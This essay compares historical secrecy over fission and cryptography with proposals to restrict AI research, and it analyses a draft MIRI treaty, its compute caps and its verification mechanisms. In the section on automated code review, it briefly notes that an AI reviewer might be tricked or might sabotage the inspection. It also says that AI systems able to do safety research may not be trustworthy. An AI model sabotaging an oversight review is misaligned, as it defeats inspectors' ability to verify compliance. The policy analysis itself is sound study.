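The American bombs of August 1945 revealed far more than the absence of fission papers had, because they showed everyone that such a weapon worked. Stalin made building one the Soviet Union's highest priority. The country tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, although American planners had expected their monopoly to last about a decade.

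People who receive a secret may not understand it, as happened with the hydrogen bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied on the American project, gave the Soviets an idea that later became central to the successful design. *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) reports that Soviet scientists didn't see its importance at the time, and that the Americans didn't either until about March 1951. The Soviets spent years on an unworkable early American design and arrived at their own version of the successful one in early 1954. A leaked hint about AI training may likewise be useless to a group that hasn't yet reached the problem it solves.

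### Information that is secret from birth

Normally the US government can classify only information that it produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further by creating a category called "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power, unless the government had declassified it. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified without an official having to review it first. Read literally, the law makes it illegal for a private citizen to share a bomb design they worked out on their own.

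The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept this rule but gave companies access to some restricted data so they could build nuclear power stations. It also let the government ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happened.

The government used that power against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a journalist without a security clearance, had pieced together the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. In March 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred the magazine from publishing his article. Warren reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom of speech for a while.

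The ban lasted about six months. During that time, other people set out to show that they could find the same information. A researcher came across a weapons report that officials had mistakenly declassified, on the open shelves of a public library at Los Alamos. On 16 September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a programmer who had assembled much of the design himself. The government dropped the case the next day, and Morland's article appeared that autumn. By going to court, the government had also told readers that Morland's account was roughly correct. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when it applies to a citizen's own work.

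A similar law for AI would be much harder to write. Few people outside weapons laboratories need to know how a hydrogen bomb works, but banks, hospitals and universities all train models, and the methods that improve dangerous systems usually improve harmless ones too.

### Codes that outsiders invented again

In January 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in a secret paper that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Sharing keys was a great practical problem for armies and embassies, which had to distribute them by courier. Ellis knew of no workable method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in January 1974.

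A example with small numbers shows how Williamson's method works. Alice and Bob openly agree on the prime number 11 and the number 2. Alice secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. Bob secretly picks 4, calculates 2⁴ = 16, and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 5. Alice raises 5 to her secret power 3 and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. Bob raises 8 to his secret power 4 and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. They now share the number 4, which neither of them sent. If the prime is hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper has no practical way to work out the secret powers from the numbers sent.

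Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published this method in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976) without knowing about GCHQ's work. The following year, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a general form of Cocks's method. GCHQ had made little practical use of its discoveries and revealed them only in December 1997, when the published methods already protected payments on the internet. Outsiders found the same answers because they had begun to face the same problem as GCHQ when companies and universities connected their computers.

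A method of breaking codes stayed secret for longer. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker has a system encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. If some differences between the encrypted versions occur more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key. IBM researchers knew of the technique by 1974, while designing what became the Data Encryption Standard, a method of encryption for American government and business. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, already knew of it and asked IBM to keep it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. Four years later Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the standard, confirmed in an IBM journal that its designers had strengthened it against this attack.

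The secrecy also hurt the defenders. Because IBM and the NSA wouldn't explain some of their design choices, critics suspected for years that the agency had built in a weakness. Other designers didn't know what to defend against, and the attack worked well on FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987.

### The NSA and the universities

In the summer of 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, that discussing cryptography at its international meetings might break arms export law. The NSA said he had written as a private citizen. Two of Hellman's students were due to present papers at Cornell University that October. Hellman gave the talks for them on the advice of a Stanford lawyer, because Stanford could more easily defend a tenured professor than a student.

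The government also used the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret, even if they have never worked for the government or taken its money. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device, and a group of inventors in Seattle received one for a voice scrambler. The government withdrew both orders within months, after public protests. The Act is still in force, with more than 5,000 secrecy orders active in recent years, but it covers only patent applicants, so it doesn't reach methods that an AI company keeps as trade secrets.

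The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the agency before publication. The NSA could request changes but couldn't enforce them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the agency objected to few papers. The scheme lost importance during the 1980s as the field grew and spread abroad.

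A case from 1989 shows how easily a voluntary system can fail. Xerox sent the NSA a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But outside reviewers already had copies, and the programmer John Gilmore obtained one and posted it online.

Breit's committee had succeeded at a similar task, but its members were fellow physicists who understood the papers, the authors feared a German bomb, and few competent people worked outside the warring countries. The NSA, by contrast, was asking civilians in peacetime to protect, among other things, its own ability to read foreign messages.

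### When code counts as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. The State Department told him he would need an arms export licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that the rule was a prior restraint, a requirement to get the government's permission before speaking. American courts rarely accept such restraints.

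In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. She reasoned that programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that it doesn't lose protection because a computer can also run it. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed with her, two to one, that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew its decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place.

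Bernstein's victory therefore left no binding appeals decision. In 2000, another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it allowed that national security might sometimes justify restrictions. The government had also weakened its own position by treating paper and disks differently. Anyone could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* with code printed in it, but not a disk with the same code.

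An American law against publishing AI methods would face the same objection, and an ordinary research paper has a stronger claim to protection than a program. Courts might treat a file of model weights differently, since people can't read ideas in it as they can in source code. None of this stops a company from choosing to keep its own methods secret or holding its employees to confidentiality agreements.

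### How long each secret lasted

Each period below runs from a discovery until a rival or the public had the same knowledge. The dates are approximate, especially where a spy may have delivered part of the secret earlier.

| Secret | Period | Years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neutrons per fission | March to April 1939 | 0.1 | Joliot's group published |
| A reactor can make material for a bomb | May to July 1940 | 0.2 | Weizsäcker's similar proposal in Germany |
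| Carbon absorbs few neutrons | 1940 to 1945 | 5 | The US government published it |
| How to build a fission bomb | 1945 to 1949 | 4 | Spying and Soviet research |
| Hydrogen bomb design, from the Soviet Union | 1951 to 1954 | 3 | Soviet rediscovery |
| Hydrogen bomb design, from the public | 1951 to 1979 | 28 | Morland and Hansen |
| Encryption without a shared secret key | 1970 to 1976 | 6 | Rediscovery at Stanford |
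| Cocks's method | 1973 to 1977 | 4 | Rediscovery at MIT |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 to 1990 | 16 | Rediscovery by Biham and Shamir |

The two entries for the hydrogen bomb show that how long a secret lasts depends heavily on whom a government wants to keep it from. The design stayed hidden from newspapers for 28 years but from the main rival for only three. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 16 years partly because few people outside the agencies studied such ciphers in the 1970s. The list is also biased towards secrets that got out, since it can't include a method that an agency still keeps secret.

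### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

In March 1939 only the groups in Paris and at Columbia were measuring the neutrons from fission, yet a single refusal ended the secrecy pact. AI has far more competent groups, and several of them had reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1. Fewer groups could test a method whose benefit appears only in a very large training run, so for such methods the number of groups that matter may be closer to the number in fission.

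During the war, the US government paid for nearly all American fission research. Physicists lost little by not publishing, because the colleagues who mattered could read their secret reports. Szilard had proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications. By contrast, AI researchers work for competing companies in several countries, and some, such as DeepSeek, attract staff by publishing. A single national project, like the one Aschenbrenner expects, would again put one country's research under a single sponsor, but it would not affect laboratories elsewhere.

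Because of the war, Fermi and Lawrence accepted secrecy in 1940 that they had resisted or would have opposed shortly before. AI companies withhold their methods even without a war, because secrecy is already profitable. But they also withhold them from one another, whereas Breit's committee passed sensitive papers on to the people who could use them. A company may also publish or license a method as soon as that becomes more profitable than secrecy.

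A lack of materials probably slowed the Soviet bomb project more than a lack of knowledge did. The Soviet Union had almost no uranium of its own when the war began, and in 1943 the target for a mine in Tajikistan was still four tons of uranium salts a year. Spies could supply designs, but the country needed mines, reactors and chemical plants before it could use them. Cryptography had no such obstacle, since anyone who understood Diffie and Hellman's paper could program a computer to use its method.

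The most advanced chips could be AI's equivalent of uranium. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that training the leading models takes many thousands of these chips, but that this could change. A laboratory without them may be unable to build a leading model even after reading about the training method. The chips are also hard to make, and a data centre holding thousands of them is hard to hide.

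The main objection to comparing AI chips with enriched uranium is that chips are ordinary commercial goods. Governments could treat large purchases of enriched uranium as suspicious because it had few civilian uses, but companies buy AI chips to recommend films, design drugs and answer customers. A buyer can also rent chips by the hour from another country. The comparison also fails for scaffolds, because almost anyone who understands a scaffold can use it, as with a published cipher.

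Better methods also reduce the compute needed for training several-fold every year, much faster than better bomb designs reduced the fissile material required. Aschenbrenner guesses that export controls make computing about three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories, and complains that leaked methods are worth a threefold increase in compute. If both guesses are right, obtaining the methods would make up for the higher price of computing.

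## A draft treaty that would ban AI research

Chip controls have a limited effect, because better methods let people do more with the chips they have. In November 2025, four researchers at MIRI proposed a treaty that would restrict both chips and research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains 15 draft articles and a commentary on them. The researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity if a company builds it before anyone knows how to make it safe. The treaty would delay its development, possibly for decades. They concede that governments aren't yet willing to sign and that the treaty's numerical limits are guesses.

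### Why a cap on computing isn't enough

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and a smaller one needs no permission. Further training of existing models may use at most 10^23 operations. Anyone whose chips together have more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) must keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

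These limits lose force as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at a fixed cap C can do what would once have taken

C × g^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it grows 9-fold in two years and 27-fold in three. A training run of 10^24 operations would then match one of 2.7 × 10^25 from the first year. After just under four years, a 10^24-operation run would match Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 without breaking the cap.

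To keep the cap as strict as it was at the start, governments would have to lower it to 1/27 of its original level within three years, and reduce the limit for unmonitored hardware from 16 chips to about 0.6 of a chip. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

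The lowest rate in use is threefold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range from threefold to 60-fold, and the upper end comes from MIRI's own study of how fast latecomers catch up.

| Improvement per year | What a run at the cap is worth after three years | Time until it matches a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27 times the cap | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000 times the cap | 2 years |
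| 60-fold | 216,000 times the cap | 1.1 years |

All these rates come from years when research was legal and training runs kept growing. A cap on training runs would probably lower them even without a research ban, because some of the largest known gains help most in very large runs, and latecomers would have no newer, stronger models to distil. But even slow progress would undermine a long treaty. At 1.5-fold a year, a run at the cap after a decade would match one that used 58 times as much compute with the original algorithms.

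Scher and colleagues give two more reasons for restricting research. Progress sometimes comes in jumps, and one as large as the transformer could undermine a treaty with little warning. Somebody might also find an approach to AI outside current machine learning that needs far less computing, so that limits on chips would hardly matter.

### What the research articles ban

The draft restricts four kinds of research:

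- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- ways to spread training over many small sites, or to get around the caps in some other way
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for a specific task, would stay legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

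A new international office would sort the restricted work into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but each government would have to monitor it and open it to review. Prohibited research would have to stop, and governments could not fund, host, teach or publish it, so a company couldn't get around the ban by hiring someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Publishing a prohibited method would itself violate the treaty, whereas American export law doesn't restrict published methods.

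Every member state would send a representative to the office, which could also redraw the categories. The United States and China would hold the real power, since they would at first be the only members of the council above it. The council would appoint a director-general, and either country could veto a technical decision. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general could change the list at once, which is quick for a treaty, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Either country could also use its veto to block a ban on a new line of research in which it had a lead.

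The rule is stricter for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Developers may use only techniques on an approved list, so they cannot use a new method in these runs until the technical body adds it.

Scaffolds probably fall outside the ban, though the draft is unclear. Its definition of the methods used to create advanced models excludes anything that doesn't change a model's weights, and gives prompting as an example. A scaffold isn't a training method either. But Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that the ban has to cover advances in the algorithms used to run a model, which could well include a scaffold. They also want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much better. A programmer with a new way of managing an agent's memory couldn't tell from this whether it was legal. The treaty would let people keep using existing models,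 and limits on training alone would miss gains from better scaffolds, like GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3.

### How much computing an invention takes

Inspectors are more likely to catch forbidden research if it needs a lot of equipment. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at what computing resources past innovations had needed. He listed 36 that developers had used in the main training phase of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and the three earlier models they build on, regardless of how often other researchers cited them. For each one, he took the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in all its experiments and noted the hardware.

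Half of the 36 took less than about 10^21 operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Barnett could work out what hardware was used for 23 of them, and a little over half of those needed less than the equivalent of eight H100s. He tested what would have happened under two strict caps set at about these levels.

| Innovation | Operations in the experiments | Hardware, in H100s | Which cap would have stopped it |
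|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 0.1 | Neither |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 6 × 10^20 | 2.6 | Neither |
| ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips | Negligible | 51 | Hardware |
| Chinchilla scaling | 10^23 | Unknown | Operations |
| FP8-LM, training with less precise arithmetic | 10^23 | 16 | Both |

Each cap alone would have stopped about half the innovations, and Barnett concludes that caps by themselves are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. But the two caps would have stopped somewhat different sets of innovations. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation, because they are faster ways to get mathematically identical results, but many of these needed a large cluster for a brief test. By Barnett's figures, both caps together would have stopped about 25 of the 36.

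Even that may overstate the effect, since researchers with few chips can run them for longer and plan their experiments more carefully. But the study also understates the effect in some ways, because it counts only published experiments. It leaves out failures, much of the later testing on larger models, and everything that companies kept secret. The number of operations used to develop a typical innovation was also growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median for 2028 would be about 10^24 operations, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, so a cap would hinder future research more than it would have hindered past research.

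The treaty would let anyone use up to 10^22 operations without permission. Half of these innovations took a tenth of that or less, counting all the experiments behind each one. The limits on computing would therefore not have restricted that half, which is the best argument for restricting the research itself.

Coming up with an idea, however, takes less computing power than proving that it works. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Google's Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who reported in 2025 that many ideas do well in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. Other ideas, such as DeepSeek's reasoning method, do poorly at small scale but well at large scale, so an outlawed group with only small models might drop a good idea. Eight hidden chips are enough to produce plausible ideas, but to find out which of them would improve a leading model, a group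 would often need a cluster big enough to attract attention.

### How inspectors would look for violations

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A state might run a secret project with tight security and hidden data centres. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break the rules, although it generally obeys the law. And academics or other researchers with little money might continue their research out of conviction, probably making slow progress unless they found a new approach. Inspectors would first have to discover the state's project, but they already know where to find OpenAI and would mainly need access.

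He describes 28 mechanisms in four groups and ranks them within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

| Group | Mechanisms | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Code review by AI | Controlled workplaces |
| Checking what declared chips do | 5 | Inspecting training runs for new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
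| Preventing spread | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Securing existing algorithms and data |

Nobody has tested the ranking. Scher puts protecting today's secrets last in its group because they are small pieces of knowledge and hard to guard. He thinks protecting them would delay a covert project at first but wouldn't assure other countries that the project had stayed behind.

**Whistleblowers.** Scher wants anonymous channels and large rewards for people inside secret projects who may be afraid of what is being built. He bases this on the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also void confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and would offer informants and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues admit that a government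 might see the payments as bribes to betray one's country. Whistleblowing works best against large projects, because a team of three has few members who might talk.

**Intelligence gathering.** Spies can watch known researchers and companies through intercepted messages, informants and financial records that show who is hiring or renting chips. An unknown AI project is harder to find than a secret weapons programme, because only its chips take up much space and research needs few of them. The search is easier because there are few experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. If twenty of these critical people stopped publishing and moved to the same town, a foreign agency might notice, much as Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing.

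**Automated code review.** Declared organisations would let an AI system read their code, experiment logs and research documents. It would report only what matters for the treaty, such as a new training algorithm in a program, so human inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. The inspectors would still have to make sure that every review covers all the code, that nobody has tricked the system, and that the system itself hasn't sabotaged the review. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs, but not for foreign inspections.

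**Pre-publication review.** Declared organisations and researchers would submit their results before publishing them, and software could clear the harmless ones quickly. Scher cites American nuclear and patent secrecy law as precedents. He ranks pre-publication review eighth of the 12 mechanisms in its group. It would catch people who don't realise their work is restricted, but anyone who wants to break the rules could avoid review by not submitting their paper. Many computer scientists also develop their code in public from the first day, so a review at the end would come too late unless they stopped doing that.

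Under the draft treaty, reviewers would inspect the code of each large training run before it starts, to check that every method in it is either already known or irrelevant to advanced AI. This is meant to keep a covert group from exploiting a secret discovery. The group might find a better method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors would be monitoring nearly all large clusters. Reviewers couldn't stop a group from using its method in a hidden data centre. They would also have trouble with progress that comes from better training text. They can see the text, but Scher concedes that it is hard to define which improvements to it a treaty should forbid.

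He expects the law to have a large effect, because most people and companies obey laws and investors avoid illegal businesses. He guesses that total effort on advanced AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it isn't based on data. If effort did fall to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would become 1.12-fold, and the total gain after three years would be 1.4-fold instead of 27-fold. But the slowdown could easily be smaller, because the people who carry on might include a well-funded state programme, and AI systems could replace some of those who stop.

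### Objections and replies

Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI, so those judging whether a research ban could work are largely the people proposing it. They are fairly frank about its drawbacks and raise many of the objections below themselves.

A government could use the same powers against its critics. An earlier MIRI paper, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), proposes monitoring researchers' computers as well as their work. The draft treaty adds interviews and checks on where people work. Scher warns that bad actors could use some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and he prefers automated checks that involve a human only when something looks wrong. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because the people who control a superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten, could hold power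 that nobody can take away. Their suggested safeguards are narrow powers, openness and control by several countries. The reply will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is likely soon. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting guaranteed surveillance to prevent a danger that may never arise. Some safeguards also weaken the checks. For example, a researcher's own government may sit in on interviews to prevent abuse, which would make it very hard for the researcher to admit to working on that government's secret project.

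Scher and colleagues also call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and hope that the damage outside AI would be negligible, but they accept that the ban might have to be fairly broad within AI. Safety research is the difficult case. The treaty would give it more time, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for safety tests, but the article on research doesn't exempt safety work by name. An office enforcing that article might well have banned reinforcement learning from human feedback, which came partly from safety research. The draft also suggests lifting the restrictions once safety researchers have a record of success over several years, though they would have to build that record without the more powerful systems that worry them most.

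Some people hope that AI systems will soon do the safety research themselves, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues respond that early systems may not be capable of this research, and that systems that are capable of it may not be trustworthy.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. He and his colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed fewer than eight H100s. The draft allows surprise inspections, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 visits a year to any one country. But the council has to approve each visit unanimously, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. A state has no right to refuse such an inspection under the Chemical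 Weapons Convention, though no state has ever requested one. The two countries would have to rely on their own spies, and hope that a method discovered in secret is of limited use without a large cluster.

AI systems that do research would also undermine the ban. Interviews, job records and whistleblowers are ways to monitor people, whereas someone can copy an AI system in minutes and run it on a few chips. Scher thinks close monitoring of software at least raises fewer moral and legal objections than close monitoring of scientists. He suggests limiting computer code to 5 percent of a model's training text and rejecting models that do well on tests of AI research, but he concedes that testers can't yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes that developers' rules for their models should forbid the models to speed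 up AI research, which would help only with models whose owners enforce the rule.

Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains such a system. A leading model may need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, and its weights fit on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a company deleted them, it couldn't prove to another country that no copy was left. By this argument, a research ban would have to take effect before such a system is trained, and nobody knows when that will be.

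The last objections concern states that don't sign. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Members of the treaty would therefore refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders and could impose sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb a data centre. A country that leaves would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its larger clusters. Scher and colleagues think leaders who understood the danger would accept the risk of such strikes, and they want the treaty to state the threat so that nobody miscalculates.

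These measures mainly target hardware. As Barnett points out, researchers could move to a country outside the treaty. They could continue their work there, since many experiments need only a few chips. If they posted a better training method online, copies of their paper would survive even if an air strike destroyed their machines. Inspectors could keep the method out of large declared training runs, but anyone with 16 chips or fewer in a member state could try it with little chance of discovery.
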